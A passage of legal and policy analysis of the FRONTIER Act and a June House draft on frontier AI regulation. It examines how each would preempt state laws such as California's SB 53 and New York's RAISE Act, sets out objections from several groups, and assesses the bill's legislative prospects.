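The sponsors plainly intend to displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan's office says the June draft would "federalize" both, along with Illinois's SB 315, and its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act names the same three laws as targets of the preemption clause. But the June draft does this badly. According to Trahan's office, it preserves state rules on activities that occur "upon or after the deployment" of a model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when or before it releases a model, and to report incidents that may happen long afterwards. California could argue that these are rules about deployment. If that argument succeeded, the draft would have little effect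 on SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by listing the banned subjects, but it leaves unclear whether states could keep enforcing existing laws. Section 9 forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that its existing duties are not new. The sponsors' summary is evidence against that reading, but courts start with the words of the statute, and the presumption against pre-emption in *Wyeth v. Levine* would favour the state. Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new" or by naming the laws it means to displace.

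Some parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would fall outside the three subjects. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention such protections. New York requires large developers to keep information about their ownership on file with the state. That filing is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk, but section 9(a)(2) also bars some registration requirements connected with developing or releasing a model. A court would have to decide whether New York's filing was one of them.

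Utah's rule is the easiest case because it governs a conversation between a business and its customer. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks laws on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than laws that change how developers train or test a model. If Utah instead required developers to train every model to identify itself as an AI, the customer would see the same message, but the June draft might well displace the law. The FRONTIER Act probably would not displace it, since such a law is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

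The duty under Colorado's law to tell a job applicant that software influenced a rejection clearly concerns the use of AI. But an employer often can't explain the software without information from the company that built it. If a state required the developer to provide documents on a model's training data, it would be regulating development to help the applicant. The June draft does not make clear whether that requirement would survive.

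California's watermarking law, SB 942, is an even better example of how rules on developing AI overlap with rules on using it. It requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The system adds the mark when someone uses it, but the company has to build in that ability beforehand. Trahan's office says the June draft would preempt the law in part.

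The FRONTIER Act's narrower approach makes most of these cases easier, but it leaves two gaps. Section 9 bars states from requiring developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting the ban to frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require reports from a smaller developer that has no federal duty to make them. The second gap favours the states. Section 9 might not cover a law that simply prohibited the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, because such a law would require no disclosure, audit or report. A developer would probably argue that the law conflicted with the Secretary's emergency powers and was therefore impliedly preempted.

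### Objections to the proposal

The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups within ten days, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft fell short of the enormity of the issue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). State lawmakers feared that Congress was again trying to take away their power to regulate, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

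The sponsors answer that the draft would extend the states' best laws to the whole country. Trahan's office also says that enforcement by both state and federal governments would keep Washington from becoming "a single point of failure". This is a good answer for residents of states with no frontier AI law, who would gain protections they now lack, but it is much less persuasive in New York, where the June draft would have replaced a 72-hour deadline for incident reports with a 15-day one.

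Labour groups had reason to want more, because the draft would do more to measure job losses than to prevent them or support the people affected. Trahan said the draft "protects workers". The layoff notices would give unions useful evidence in bargaining, but the FRONTIER Act does not require them, so workers would not benefit from them if Congress passed that bill alone.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it preempted so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection by narrowing the preemption. But it worsens another part of the problem by permanently barring states from improving on the federal rules for disclosure, audits and incident reports. If those rules proved weak, only Congress or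 the Commerce Department could strengthen them.

Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both texts, said in July that the process had worked because researchers, experts and civil society advocates had helped to produce a better bill. His colleague Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia called the bill "not perfect" but argued that Congress needed something that could become law. This is a reasonable defence of a compromise on audits but a weaker one of preemption without an end date, since a first attempt that its own supporters consider imperfect is a good candidate for an expiry date.

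Conservatives have objected to the bill's preemption of state laws, as Doug Fiefia did, and also to its regulation of companies. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Houchin told conservatives who defend state power that fifty different laws would hold American companies back against China, and that states could still protect children. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, told those who feared overregulation that the FRONTIER Act covers only a handful of companies. His reply is convincing about cost, but it would not satisfy a Republican who objects to letting a cabinet secretary shut down a private company's product.

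### Prospects

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. In September, the legislation tracker LegiScan still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This is compatible with Charles's report that major parts of the package had passed through committee, because the June draft combines several bills and the parts on research or the workforce could advance without the frontier rules. A package reduced to those parts would be easier to pass but would leave the dispute over preemption unresolved.

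The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, six weeks after the governors published their principles, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Obernolte's hope of passing a bipartisan bill by the end of the year was therefore very optimistic. Even if the House passed the bill, it would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where negotiators had been working on a different text. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said in September that he was open to "light touch" regulation, while Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

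The midterms made a law closer to the governors' principles more likely. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Trahan will then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, would normally become its chair and decide whether the committee takes up a new version of the bill. Democrats who thought the June draft too weak will have more power to insist on stricter duties and a federal floor, which is roughly the direction Trahan took in November.

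A floor would be harder to pass with Republican votes. Many Republicans support new duties on developers only in exchange for a single national standard, and Democrats will still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. A compromise might displace state laws only where the federal duties are at least as strict, or it might bring back the three-year limit. The governors could accept the first option fairly easily, but under the NGA's own test they would have to oppose even a temporary ceiling unless they decided the national interest justified it.
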